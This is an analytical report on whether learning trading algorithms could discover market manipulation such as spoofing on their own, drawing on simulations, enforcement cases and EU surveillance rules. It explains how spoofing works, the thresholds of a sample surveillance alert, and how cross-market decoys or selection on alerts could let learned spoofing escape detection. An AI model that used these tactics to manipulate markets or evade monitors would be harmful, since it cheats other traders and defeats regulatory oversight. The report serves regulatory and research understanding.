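Some replays are more realistic than this. In Byrd's social media experiment, the program's orders went into the simulated book alongside the recorded ones, so a large purchase used up the available offers and the next shares cost more. The recorded traders still could not react to the program's orders. Byrd wrote that the experiment needed "an agent capable of being manipulated", so he built the sentiment trader. The experiment therefore shows that a program can find a gullible trader if there is one, but it does not show how many such traders there are on Nasdaq.

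### Where a program could see the response

A trading firm could train its program in a simulator where other traders react to its orders, as Byrd did. JPMorgan has not said whether the simulated trades it used to train LOXM included reactions to fake orders.

The simulator could easily be wrong about the size of the reaction. Suppose it assumes a rise of 1 cent when the true figure is 0.3 cents. The program would learn to spoof in training and then lose $1.02 on every decoy in the real market. This would still be manipulation, since the EU's ban applies even if a scheme loses money. A real case of learned spoofing therefore requires that spoofing was profitable in training and that the firm missed it before launch, but not that the simulator was accurate. A firm that also tested the program on a replay would see the decoys lose money and might well drop them. The danger is greatest at a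 firm that trains and tests in the same simulator.

Another way to include the response is to fit a model to real data. For example, a firm could take the link that Cartea and colleagues measured between a sell-heavy book and selling in Apple's shares, and put it into a simulator as a rule. A program trained there would learn to bring in sellers by tilting the book with its own orders. But in the real data, the same bad news may have caused both the tilt and the selling, and a decoy order adds only the tilt. The program would therefore learn the tactic even if tilting the book did not cause selling in the real market.

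Tsaknaki and colleagues tested how well a firm could find profitable manipulation using a fitted model. They simulated 500 ordinary orders, estimated price impact from them and calculated the most profitable manipulation. They gave the method the correct form of the price equation, which no real firm would have. With volatility based on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, the estimated exponent for lasting price impact was 0.99, but the true value was 0.1. At an exponent of 1, the standard assumption, every round trip in their model loses money, so a firm relying on that estimate would miss nearly all the opportunity. Over 100 repeats of the whole procedure, the resulting strategies lost money on average. The result differed significantly from zero in 46% of the repeats, and in 33% when 5,000 orders were used.

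Reinforcement learning did better on the same amount of data when volatility was lower. At the middle of three settings, the program made a small but statistically significant profit after 500 rounds, while the fitted model lost money with 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000. Learning by trial and error does not require estimating the impact formula. A firm's own analysts might therefore study its data, find no profitable manipulation, and then deploy a program that finds one.

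### Learning with real money

The remaining option is to let the program experiment in the live market, where the response is real. This may be quite cheap for a single trick, although the usual objection is that it costs too much. In the decoy example, suppose the price typically moves about 3 cents in ten seconds. Including the occasional $200 loss, the result of one decoy has a standard deviation of about $42. If the average gain is $5.98, the program needs about 200 attempts to distinguish it from chance at the common threshold of two standard errors. If nobody responds to the decoys, 200 attempts cost about $800, a negligible amount for a large market maker.

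The program takes much longer to find a weaker response. With an average rise of 0.5 cents, the decoy earns 98 cents and the program needs about 7,300 attempts. During that time the market may change, or the program may stop using the decoy after a run of poor results by chance.

The program also has to find the trick. Byrd's program had six actions, and a basic spoof takes four of them in order: buy, post a low bid, sell, cancel. Choosing at random, it would hit on that sequence once in 1,296 tries on average. If it also had to choose among ten prices and ten sizes for the bid, the odds would be one in 129,600. Learning shortens the search, because a program can become good at buying and selling first and then learn that a waiting bid helps. A simulator can run through the attempts overnight, but a firm trading real money would probably restrict random experiments long before the program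 had made that many.

A program may learn to manipulate prices more easily from a market maker's existing records than by trying decoy orders at random. The firm will sometimes have had bids waiting, by chance, just before it sold. If prices tended to rise on those occasions, a program trained on the records could learn to place bids before selling.

Rare catastrophic losses are a bigger obstacle in real markets than the average cost. Byrd found that his spoofing program occasionally suffered such losses, probably because its fake orders were filled. The program could keep trading the next day in a simulation, but a real trading desk would switch it off, and the managers who investigated might also discover the spoofing.

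Firms also check orders automatically before they reach the exchange, as US and EU rules require. These pre-trade limits typically cap the size of an order, its distance from the current price and the number of messages. A tight cap on size would make spoofing much less profitable. In Byrd's simulated market, cutting orders from 1,000 shares to 750 reduced the program's profit by about three quarters, though it still earned 58 times as much as the version that couldn't cancel orders. Market makers need generous limits to do their job, and a size limit applies to honest quotes as well as decoys.

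### Traders who adapt

Byrd's spoofing simulation looks least realistic in how the losing traders behave. His averages imply that when the spoofer used 2,500-share orders, the ten traders who read the order book lost a combined total of about $7 million a day. The spoofer collected less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the other thousand traders. The ten kept following the book because Byrd had given them no way to learn. Nine of them had been losing money even without a spoofer. A real firm would have changed its strategy or stopped trading long before.

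The sentiment trader in the social media experiment had the same weakness. Byrd suggested replacing it with a learning trader, which could start to ignore the feed once the posts became too misleading. He expected this change to strengthen the evidence.

Adaptation probably limits spoofing without ending it. Suppose a trader gains 1 cent a share by following a lopsided book when it is genuine and loses 2 cents when it is fake. If a share q of lopsided books are fake, following them pays as long as:

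(1 − q) × 1 > q × 2

That holds whenever q is below one third. A trader in this position should keep reading the order book even if a quarter of the signals are false, so a spoofer can keep taking money from that trader. Coscia's profits in oil futures are consistent with this. The other participants in those markets were real, many were presumably sophisticated, and enough of them kept responding for him to profit.

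A program that learned to spoof against opponents whose strategies never changed would probably earn much less in a real market, and might have to spoof sparingly to earn anything. The spoofing could still continue even if it earned only a few hundred dollars a day, roughly what Coscia's program made on one successful spoofing sequence.

### Market noise

The learning program of Tsaknaki and colleagues failed when volatility was set to a level based on Microsoft's shares. At that volatility, even strategies calculated from the true price equation earned no statistically significant profit in 1,000 test rounds. The learning program made an average of 0.0011 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.0434, so it would take about 6,200 rounds to distinguish its profit from chance.

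The researchers assumed that a large order takes 0.39 of a trading day. If each round took that long, 6,200 rounds would take nearly ten years in one stock. A firm trading 100 similar stocks at once could collect the same evidence in about five weeks, so noise is less of a barrier for a large firm than for a small one.

The test may also exaggerate the noise. The researchers calculated the volatility figure of 0.0168 for a whole order, but their simulation adds noise of that size at each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, that volatility would be about 0.0037 per step. If price impact stayed the same, this would be close to the middle setting of 0.0030, at which the program made a significant profit.

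Noise is also a smaller problem for spoofing than for a pump-and-dump, because a spoof is over so quickly. If prices move randomly, the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so a spoof lasting a quarter of a second would face about 1/190 as much noise as a pump-and-dump lasting 0.39 of a trading day. The gain per unit is small too, but Coscia's two cents a barrel would have stood out against the typical price movement in a quarter of a second. The failure of a slow pump-and-dump at realistic volatility is therefore weak evidence about whether a fast program could learn to spoof.

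### Does it matter that the program can't tell?

Goldstein is not much worried about whether results from experiments with algorithms hold outside the laboratory, because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. He called such results "quite credible".

He is right about the kind of program he studied, because its table of estimated values doesn't record whether the money is real. The program would learn the same way on a real exchange if the situations and rewards were the same, but they would not be.

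In Goldstein's collusion study, the same algorithm gave different results depending on how much random trading there was in the market. The programs colluded when there was little, because each could tell from the price whether the others were holding back. They also colluded when there was a great deal, because a few large losses had taught them to avoid aggressive trading, even when it would have been profitable. They did not end up colluding at levels in between. To predict what the algorithm would do on a real exchange, one would have to know how the amount of random trading there compares with the levels in the study, and experiments on the algorithm can't show that.

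In an earlier version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, from July 2024, Goldstein and his co-authors described the study more modestly, as "qualitative and intended as a proof-of-concept demonstration". Byrd, who has built several simulated markets, wrote that it can be hard to show rigorously that a simulated market is an adequate substitute for a real one.

Goldstein's argument is also weaker for language models. A language model may well detect from its instructions that a market is artificial, and behave differently as a result. The bubbles Ouyang and Sui studied changed with the wording of the prompt, so a result from one prompt may not hold for a trading firm that uses another.

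The strongest reason to think the spoofing simulations carry over to real markets is that they don't all use the same market model. Byrd filled an order book with a thousand simple traders, while Cartea and colleagues gave a market maker a mathematical model informed by Nasdaq data, and spoofing emerged in both. Both simulations assume that other traders respond to the order book, as real traders did to Coscia's fake orders. So it is reasonable to expect that a program able to post and cancel orders freely, and to learn from the reactions, could discover spoofing in at least some real markets.

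Nobody can estimate from the simulations how often this would happen or how much it would earn. Both depend on how far prices now move in response to a fake order (r in the decoy example), which outsiders can't easily measure. A large market maker could estimate it fairly well from its own cancelled orders. The estimate would show whether the firm's learning systems could profit from spoofing, so a regulator would also have good reason to ask for it.

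## What past cases of algorithmic manipulation contain

When regulators or prosecutors bring a case, they can demand a firm's code and messages and question the people who built its programs. A simulation can only show what a program might learn. If a confirmed case of learned manipulation exists, it is most likely to be in an enforcement file.

### What Coscia ordered

Coscia ran his scheme on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and in London oil futures. In 2015 a federal jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Judge Ripple (2017) upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia*. According to the evidence the jury heard, two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader placed more than 450,000 large orders over about ten weeks in 2011 and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

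Jeremiah Park designed both programs and testified that Coscia had asked for decoys, which Park took to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The code cancelled a large order if a set time had passed, usually some milliseconds, if part of a large order had traded, or if the small order on the other side had traded in full. At the appeal hearing, Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

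The court relied on six pieces of evidence that Coscia had meant to cancel. Two came from Park, and the other four were statistics:

- Coscia accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent futures over two months.
- On the CME, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second. For other high-frequency traders, the figure was 65%.
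- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

A program that had learned to spoof on its own could easily produce numbers like these. Without Park, a jury might still have convicted on the statistics, but nobody would have known for certain how the pattern got into the code.

In this case Coscia, rather than his program, did the learning. He told the CFTC that he had watched the screen for a long time and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. He paid somebody to write the code. Cartea and colleagues measured much the same relationship in Apple's shares, and Byrd's program found a way to exploit it through trial and error.

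The CFTC also asked him why the program protected the large orders from trading but not the small ones, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury had good reason not to accept this answer, since he had commissioned the program. Someone who had only chosen a learning program's reward and started its training might give the same answer truthfully.

The trial also supplied evidence on whether real traders fall for fake orders, which simulations leave open. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said it had lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds. One from Teza Technologies put his loss at $10,000 in an hour, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets thought his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". These were specialists in algorithmic trading, whereas the traders in Byrd's simulated market were fixed programs that fake orders could easily mislead.

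### Sarao's programmer

Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in west London. One of his programs kept large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they put downward pressure on the price without being filled. On May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, he changed these orders more than 19,000 times. US authorities said the orders had contributed to the crash, though people still dispute how much. His emails to software suppliers referred openly to spoofing. In 2016 he pleaded guilty over trading between 2009 and 2014, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million.

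He clearly devised the scheme. The case against one of his programmers is more useful here because it tested what happens when the person who wrote the code may not have known its purpose.

Orders at the same price normally trade in order of arrival, so the last in the queue is the least likely to trade. Sarao wanted software that would keep his orders at the back of the queue. Jitesh Thakkar's Chicago company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a program that changed an order's size by one contract whenever another order arrived behind it, which sent it to the back again.

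In 2018, prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing (Justice Department, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*). According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the judge acquitted him of conspiracy partway through the trial because there was no evidence of any agreement with Sarao. The jury then split 10–2 in his favor on the spoofing counts, and the government decided not to retry him.

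Perkins Coie wrote after the mistrial that the dispute over those counts was whether Thakkar knew Sarao would use the program to spoof. Thakkar had never met Sarao in person, and argued that Sarao had told him only that he wanted his orders at the back of the queue. Thakkar's company earned $24,000 for the software and, Perkins Coie noted, no share of Sarao's profits. Park faced no charges, although Coscia had told him much more about decoys.

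Rosen (2020) reported that the CFTC had agreed to drop its civil claims against Thakkar, while his company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay $72,600, about three times its fee.

Prosecutors had Thakkar's program, a specification that made little sense for anyone who wanted to trade, and a confession from his customer, Sarao, but they still could not prove that Thakkar knew the program was meant for spoofing. A developer who trains a system to earn money is less directly involved in any spoofing than Thakkar was, because the developer never writes the order pattern. If such a system spoofed and nobody at the firm noticed, prosecutors would also have no trader like Sarao to convict.

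### Athena's closing prices

Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, manipulated closing prices by trading real shares. The SEC (2014) called this the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. Athena's algorithm, which the firm named Gravy, sent a burst of orders in the last two seconds of almost every trading day from June to December 2009. These trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks just before the close. Athena paid $1 million to settle and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

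Nasdaq sets the closing price in an auction. When buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, another firm can agree to supply the difference at the closing price. Athena agreed to do this, then bought the shares it needed in the ordinary market shortly before the auction, which pushed up the price at which it would sell them.

Suppose a firm agrees to sell 10,000 shares in the auction while the price is $20.00. It buys 5,000 shares quietly at $20.00, then buys the other 5,000 in a final burst that drives the price steadily up to $20.05, paying an average of $20.025 for that second half. It then sells all 10,000 at $20.05 and makes $375. If its buying had not moved the price, it would have made nothing.

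More generally, let Q be the number of shares, *f* the fraction that the firm saves for the burst, and *k* the price rise if it bought everything in the burst. If the price rises in proportion to the size of the burst, and quiet buying has no effect, the profit is:

Q × k × (f − f²/2)

In the example, *k* is 10 cents and *f* is one half. The profit keeps growing as *f* rises to 1, where it reaches $500. If a developer let a computer choose *f* by comparing each day's live profits, the burst would keep getting bigger. This would be tuned manipulation, even though the developer never decided to manipulate the close. A search over recorded prices would not find this strategy, because *k* is zero there.

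At Athena, people tuned the algorithm. *Athena* (2014), a blog post by Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, quotes the emails in the SEC's order. One manager wanted to make sure "we always do our gravy with enough size". When the usual burst didn't happen on one occasion, someone complained in another email of "extremely poor prices" and "no price impact at all". Somebody also warned colleagues not to "kill the golden goose".

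So Athena's managers compared results with and without the burst and kept whichever made more money. A reinforcement-learning program makes the same comparison, but without emails that record it. If Athena had automated this step, the trades and closing prices would have been the same, but the SEC would have found it much harder to prove intent under Rule 10b-5.

### Jane Street in India

Jane Street, the US trading firm in the largest recent case, is a heavy user of machine learning. In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI issued this interim order before hearing the firm's side.

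*Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025), an Indian lawyer's account of the order, describes the alleged pattern, which occurred on days when index options expired. From 9:15 to 11:46 a.m., Jane Street bought bank shares and futures on those shares, often paying more than the last traded price and accounting for over 20% of trading in several of them. Meanwhile, it used options to bet on a fall in the index, at prices its own buying had made more attractive. From 11:49 it sold the shares and futures, the index came under pressure, and the options gained value.

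SEBI examined 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025. It found this pattern on 15 of them and heavy trading near the close on the other three, according to SCC Online's *SEBI restrains JS Group from accessing securities market; prohibits buying/selling/dealing in Securities*. SEBI calculated that on January 17, 2024, Jane Street lost about 616 million rupees on shares and futures and made about 7.35 billion on options.

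The alleged Bank Nifty strategy resembles, in outline, the benchmark manipulation that a program learned in simulations by Wellman's group. A learning system could plausibly discover the strategy, but only if it were rewarded for the combined profit from shares and options. A program rewarded for the share trades alone would have learned to avoid them, because they lost money.

SEBI called the strategy a "deliberately devised device" and did not allege that a program had discovered it. Its evidence of deliberate design was mostly the trading itself. In the order, as quoted by Global Trading, SEBI stressed the scale of the purchases and their rapid reversal "without any plausible economic rationale" apart from the options positions. This is weaker evidence that somebody devised the strategy than Athena's emails or Park's testimony, because one would expect the same trades from a program that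 had learned the scheme as from a person who had planned it.

As further evidence of what Jane Street knew, SEBI said the firm had carried on despite a warning from the National Stock Exchange in February 2025. SCC Online reports three more days of heavy trading near the close in May, this time in options on a different index, Nifty. If SEBI's allegation is true, the managers would have had a clear warning by February, so even if a program had learned the strategy, its later use would be hard to call unintended.

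Jane Street denies manipulation. *Jane Street to challenge India ban says it engaged in basic arbitrage* (Reuters, 2025) quotes an internal email in which the firm described the trades as "basic index arbitrage trading", which means buying whichever is cheaper, the shares or the derivatives based on them, and selling the other. On this account too, people chose the strategy, and they had a lawful reason for it. But the two sides of a simple arbitrage roughly match, and by SEBI's figures for January 17, the options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures.

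In September 2026 Jane Street also argued before the Securities Appellate Tribunal that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation, as Kochuveedan (2026) reported in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. In October its lawyer told the tribunal that the index stocks had risen while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). If this happened regularly, it would count against SEBI's account, but it wouldn't disprove it, because a share's price can rise even while one firm's sales slow the increase.

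No ruling on the accusation itself has followed. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that on October 21 the tribunal reserved its decision on a narrower question, whether SEBI must give Jane Street more records. The firm wants complete order logs, including counterparties, times, prices and quantities. SEBI replied that it had already supplied the records it relied on, that the counterparties were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion with them, and that its investigation was continuing. SEBI had lifted the trading ban once Jane Street deposited the money, but in early October the firm still had not resumed trading in India.

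Whoever wins this dispute, order logs can't show how Jane Street arrived at its strategy.

SEBI has also brought smaller cases. In September 2026, it acted against two related companies over futures trades that allegedly distorted the prices of thinly traded shares to benefit options positions, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The alleged method therefore doesn't require Jane Street's technology. Earlier that year, SEBI's *Confirmatory Order* in a spoofing case named four people and the brokerage Patel Wealth Advisors.

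### Algorithms that did what nobody wanted

A case of machine-learned manipulation would probably resemble a dispute in which a regulator objected to the effects of a firm's ordinary strategy more than it would resemble Coscia's case. In one such dispute, the French markets regulator, the AMF, fined Virtu Financial Europe €5 million in December 2015 for market manipulation and for ignoring the exchange's rules. The conduct dated from 2009, when the firm was called Madison Tyler Europe.

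The AMF found that the firm's algorithms had placed and cancelled orders so quickly that they distorted what other traders saw in the order book. The Trade reports that, in 27 leading French shares, the firm sent 62.7% of all messages on Euronext Paris but made 2% of the trades. A quarter of its orders lasted less than 10 milliseconds. Its ratio of messages to trades was about 80 times that of all other traders combined.

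This could have come from quoting on several platforms at once. According to Pinsent Masons' *French regulator fines firms €5 million for high-speed trading breaches*, the strategy began by finding the best bid or offer for a share on one platform, usually Euronext. Quoting this way takes many messages, although the honest market maker in Khomyn and Putniņš's example sent only 102 per trade. Euronext had given the firm an exemption, and the AMF fined the exchange €5 million as well, for failing to stay neutral. Both companies planned to appeal.

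Of these cases, Virtu's is the closest to manipulation that nobody intended. It involved a strategy whose messages misled other traders, without a decoy order like Coscia's or an email like Athena's. But an unintended pattern is not necessarily machine-learned, because a person can design a fast quoting strategy without foreseeing its effect on the order book, and people ordinarily designed such strategies themselves in 2009.

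Regulators have usually treated real accidents as failures of control. In August 2012, Knight Capital left obsolete code on one of its servers. In 45 minutes, the firm bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares it did not want and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards, not for manipulation. In 2011, CME had similarly fined the Chicago firm Infinium Capital Management $850,000 for failing to properly supervise malfunctioning programs. A firm is much less likely to notice a program that has learned to spoof, because it works as trained and makes money, whereas the programs in these cases were broken and lost money.

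Self-trades are another kind of accident. Two programs at one firm happen to trade with each other, and the result looks like wash trading. Since 2014, FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has required firms to have procedures against patterns of self-trading by related algorithms. It generally accepts trades between unrelated algorithms as genuine. Self-trades can happen without any learning, so calling them learned manipulation would require evidence that training had favored them, for instance because a program earned rebates on its volume.

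A Norwegian case came closer to the behavior seen in simulations, although people discovered the strategy. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out that the market maker Timber Hill's algorithm changed its quotes by the same amount after a small trade as after a large one. They bought thinly traded shares in several small purchases, each of which raised the algorithm's price, and then sold the whole holding to it at the higher price. A court convicted them in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

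This market closely resembles the one that Tsaknaki and colleagues invented. Two people with ordinary brokerage accounts found such an opportunity on a real exchange. A reinforcement-learning program that traded repeatedly against Timber Hill could probably have found it too, and the acquittals suggest that a Norwegian court might not have called its trading manipulation.

### Which cases reach a decision

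In none of these cases has anyone shown that a program learned to manipulate a market. In the cases that led to guilty verdicts, pleas or settlements for deliberate manipulation, the strongest evidence is usually what somebody said or wrote. In 2019, the trading firm Tower Research Capital paid $67 million over spoofing in futures markets, a case Kansal compares with Jane Street's. Tower had the technology to use learning systems, but there too the authorities traced the spoofing to particular traders.

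One explanation is that manipulation nearly always starts with a person. Another is that prosecutors can win only the cases that start with one. Ripple wrote that the US ban on spoofing confines criminal cases to "the pool of traders who exhibit the requisite criminal intent". He meant to reassure honest traders, but it also means that when an algorithm learns to spoof without anyone intending it, there should never be a spoofing conviction, however common such spoofing is.

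A rough calculation shows how strong this filter could be. Let L be the share of algorithmic manipulation that is learned, and let p and q be the chances that the authorities win a manipulation case over a learned and a programmed scheme. Learned cases then make up this share of the decisions:

L × p / (L × p + (1 − L) × q)

Suppose that 20% of manipulation is learned, and that the authorities win cases over 10% of programmed schemes but only 1% of learned ones. Learned cases would then make up about 2.4% of decisions, and there would be a 78% chance that ten decisions included none. If the authorities were equally good at both kinds, that chance would be only 11%. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold difference doesn't seem excessive given what happened in the Thakkar case. If the difference is that large, ten decisions without a learned case are only weak evidence that learned manipulation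 is absent from live markets.

The filter is weaker where liability depends on effects, as it did for Virtu. But a regulator can then fine a firm without establishing whether a person or a training process produced the trading pattern. A case of machine-learned manipulation could therefore already be among such decisions, recorded as ordinary market abuse.

The defendants' arguments are some evidence that machine learning played no part in these cases, but not much evidence about firms that never faced charges. In the United States, a trader accused of spoofing would have much to gain from proving that the program had taught itself to spoof, since that would undermine the claim of intent. Coscia argued instead that his orders were real and open to anyone, and Thakkar that he had not known what Sarao was doing. Jane Street, whose case falls under Indian law, defends its trades as legitimate.

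The bigger limitation is the age of the conduct.

| Case | When the trading took place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | 2009 | Settlement in 2014 |
| Virtu | 2009 | Fine in 2015 |
| Sarao | 2009 to 2014 | Guilty plea in 2016 |
| Coscia | 2011 | FCA fine in 2013, US conviction in 2015 |
| Mizuho traders | 2016 | Tribunal decision in 2025 |
| Jane Street | 2023 to 2025 | Undecided |

All the trading in the decided cases took place before 2017, when JPMorgan began using LOXM. Reinforcement learning was already an established research field, but few trading firms had probably used it for live orders, so it is unlikely to appear in these case files. The cases are good evidence of how people manipulated markets with algorithms in the early 2010s, but they tell us little about today's systems.

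## Whether a real case would be noticed and traced to learning

To identify a real case of learned spoofing, someone would have to notice the pattern in a system's orders and then show that it came from training. Surveillance is reasonably good at catching a simple spoof, but it reveals very little about how the spoof got into the program, because that evidence is inside the trading firm.

### What exchanges and regulators record

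The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires European exchanges to log when a trader placed, changed or cancelled each order, when it traded, and where it stood in the queue. They must also log which firm sent the order, which client it was for, whether it was part of a market-making strategy, and which person or algorithm at the firm was responsible. The UK inherited these rules from the EU.

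Firms separately report their completed trades to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires those reports to name any algorithm that made the decision, on the grounds that algorithms "may be responsible for market abuse". The firm gives each algorithm its own identifier and must use it consistently, so an investigator can collect one algorithm's trades over several months.

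The identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm learns. It refers to a set of code or a trading strategy, but a neural network's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining can change these weights every night while the code stays the same, so a firm could plausibly keep the same identifier for a program that began spoofing after it was retrained.

Regulators don't seem eager to ask for more data. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, decided in June 2025 not to propose changes to either set of rules, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR Update 3 August 2026* (2026) explains that the FCA has cut the number of fields in UK trade reports from 65 to 52.

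In the United States, exchanges and brokers report their orders, cancellations and trades in shares and options to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It doesn't cover futures, which Coscia and Sarao traded.

Trade reports do little to expose spoofing because they leave out orders that never trade. In the sequence the FCA reconstructed, Coscia's purchase of 17 lots would have appeared in a trade report, but the 261 lots he offered for sale would not. Only exchanges and firms hold records of orders like these, and regulators in the EU have mostly had to ask for them. Azzutti points out that exchanges had no duty to send order data continuously, so regulators relied heavily on exchanges and firms to detect and report abuse. He doubts that exchanges always have good reason to look hard for abuse, since they compete for the business of the firms they monitor. Some regulators, including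 the Dutch AFM, also monitor trading themselves.

### How a spoofing alert works

The trading firm itself would probably notice first. The article *Automated surveillance system to detect market manipulation* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor all their own orders and produce alerts by the next trading day. If an alert looks serious, the firm's compliance staff have to tell the exchange or send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report. These reports are confidential, so a firm could catch its own program spoofing and report it without the public hearing about it.

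A simple alert might go off when all of the following happen:

- A firm trades on one side of the book while its waiting orders on the other side are at least ten times as large.
- It placed those large orders no more than five seconds before the trade.
- It cancels most of them within a second after the trade.
- The sequence occurs at least five times in a day.

Coscia's program would easily have set off this alert. Its sell orders were about 15 times the size of its purchase, it cancelled all of them within 33 milliseconds of starting to buy, and it often repeated the pattern hundreds of times a day. A program that had taught itself the same method would also set off the alert, because the rule does not depend on intent.

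Honest traders set off such alerts as well. Suppose an exchange sees a million sequences of orders a day that could be spoofs, of which ten are. An alert that catches 90% of spoofs and wrongly flags one honest sequence in 1,000 will produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a tighter rule flags only one honest sequence in 10,000 but catches only half the spoofs, it will produce five real alarms and about 100 false ones. Staff then have far fewer alerts to review, but they miss five spoofs a day instead of one. These figures are invented, but any surveillance team faces the same choice, because reducing either false alarms or missed spoofs tends to increase the other. EU law requires firms to review their systems every year for both kinds of error.

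Software that learns from examples could improve on simple rules, but Azzutti notes that regulators have few confirmed cases of spoofing and that artificial data are only as good as the assumptions behind them. A detector trained on spoofing strategies written by people may not recognize one that a program learned. According to Azzutti, the AFM has been working with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, to simulate how spoofing works and how it affects markets.

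A firm's own alerts could also make a learned spoof harder to find. Suppose a firm trains 100 versions of a market-making program, ten of them spoof, and its surveillance catches eight. The firm discards those eight and launches the most profitable of the remaining 92. If spoofing is profitable, the launched version may well be one of the two spoofers that the alerts missed. The procedure therefore favors spoofing that evades detection, even though nobody intended it to.

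### Patterns that would be easier to miss

A program could post fake bids on one exchange and sell on another. This can work because market makers who see heavy buying interest on one exchange tend to raise their prices on the others. The first exchange's records would show only cancelled bids, which are normal, and the second's would show only a sale.

The firm has records of all its own orders, so it could match the two halves. Outsiders have found that harder because, in the EU, they have mostly monitored one market at a time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) states that the growing number of exchanges makes abuse across several of them more likely. National regulators that oversee the main cross-border stock markets had until June 5, 2026, to set up ongoing sharing of order data. Bonds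 and futures are due to be added by June 2028 if ESMA recommends it.

Shared data will help least when the two halves of the manipulation involve different assets. A program might place decoy orders in an index future and trade a fund that tracks the same index. An alert would have to take into account that the two prices move together, and by how much. Risk.net reported in June 2026 that trading desks were being pressed to improve this kind of monitoring, and that AI could help with it (Haque, 2026, *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*).

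Patterns that involve two firms are even harder to detect. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, one market maker's algorithm learned to exploit another's false signals. If that happened between two real firms, each would see only its own side of the pattern. An exchange or regulator could see both sides but might not connect them. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that regulators are using AI to monitor communication as well as exposures, but monitoring communication won't help if the programs never communicated.

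A slow pump-and-dump would also not trigger a spoofing alert, because it consists of real trades and needs no cancellations. Under the Commission's 2026 changes, regulators are to consider that manipulation can last much more or much less than a day.

A program that learned a version of Coscia's scheme and used it in one market at one firm would therefore probably set off an alert, though busy staff might dismiss it. If the program spread its orders across markets, the chance of anyone noticing would be much lower.

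### Why order records can't settle the origin

Suppose that an investigator has established that an algorithm was spoofing and wants to know whether it learned to. Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | learned) / P(evidence | programmed)

If one spoofing algorithm in 20 learned to spoof and people programmed the rest to do it, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% chance, that a given spoofing algorithm learned to. The order records show decoys, a trade and a quick cancellation. If a learned spoof and a programmed one are equally likely to leave those records, the fraction comparing the two likelihoods equals 1, and the chance stays at 5% even after another million orders of the same kind.

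Training records can greatly change the odds between the two explanations. Suppose the code has no instruction to post decoy orders, and the version saved before one training run doesn't spoof but the next version does. Investigators then retrain the program. It spoofs again with the original reward, but not when they remove other traders' reactions from its training. The table gives illustrative figures for how likely each finding is under each explanation, given the findings before it.

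| Evidence | Likelihood if learned | Likelihood if programmed | Chance that it was learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | | | 5% |
| Order records | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Code and saved versions | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| Retraining | 70% | 5% | 97% |

The result still depends on the starting assumption. If only one spoofing algorithm in 1,000 had learned to spoof, the same evidence would raise the chance of a learned case to about 36%.

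Real order records might be slightly more useful than this. If the spoofing grew gradually over several weeks while the algorithm's identifier stayed the same, that would fit a program that was still learning. But a trader who kept adjusting a hand-written program could produce much the same records. If gradual growth were twice as likely with a learning program as with a hand-written one, seeing it would raise the chance that the spoofing was learned only from 5% to about 10%.

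Azzutti mentions a more sophisticated tool, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a program's behavior the reward it seems to maximize. Applied to a spoofer, it might show that the orders make sense only as a way to profit from misled traders. That would be useful evidence of manipulation, but it wouldn't show whether the program learned to spoof or was written to do so, since a person who writes a spoofing program is after the same profit.

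### What would show that a program learned it

Investigators would need most of the following from the firm:

| Evidence | What would point to learning |
|---|---|
| The reward | It paid for trading profit and contained nothing about decoys |
| The allowed actions | They were ordinary orders and cancellations, with no ready-made spoof |
| Training logs | Spoofing was rare at first and spread as it earned more |
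| Earlier versions | They didn't spoof until a particular training run |
| Designers' messages | Nobody asked for decoys or expected them |
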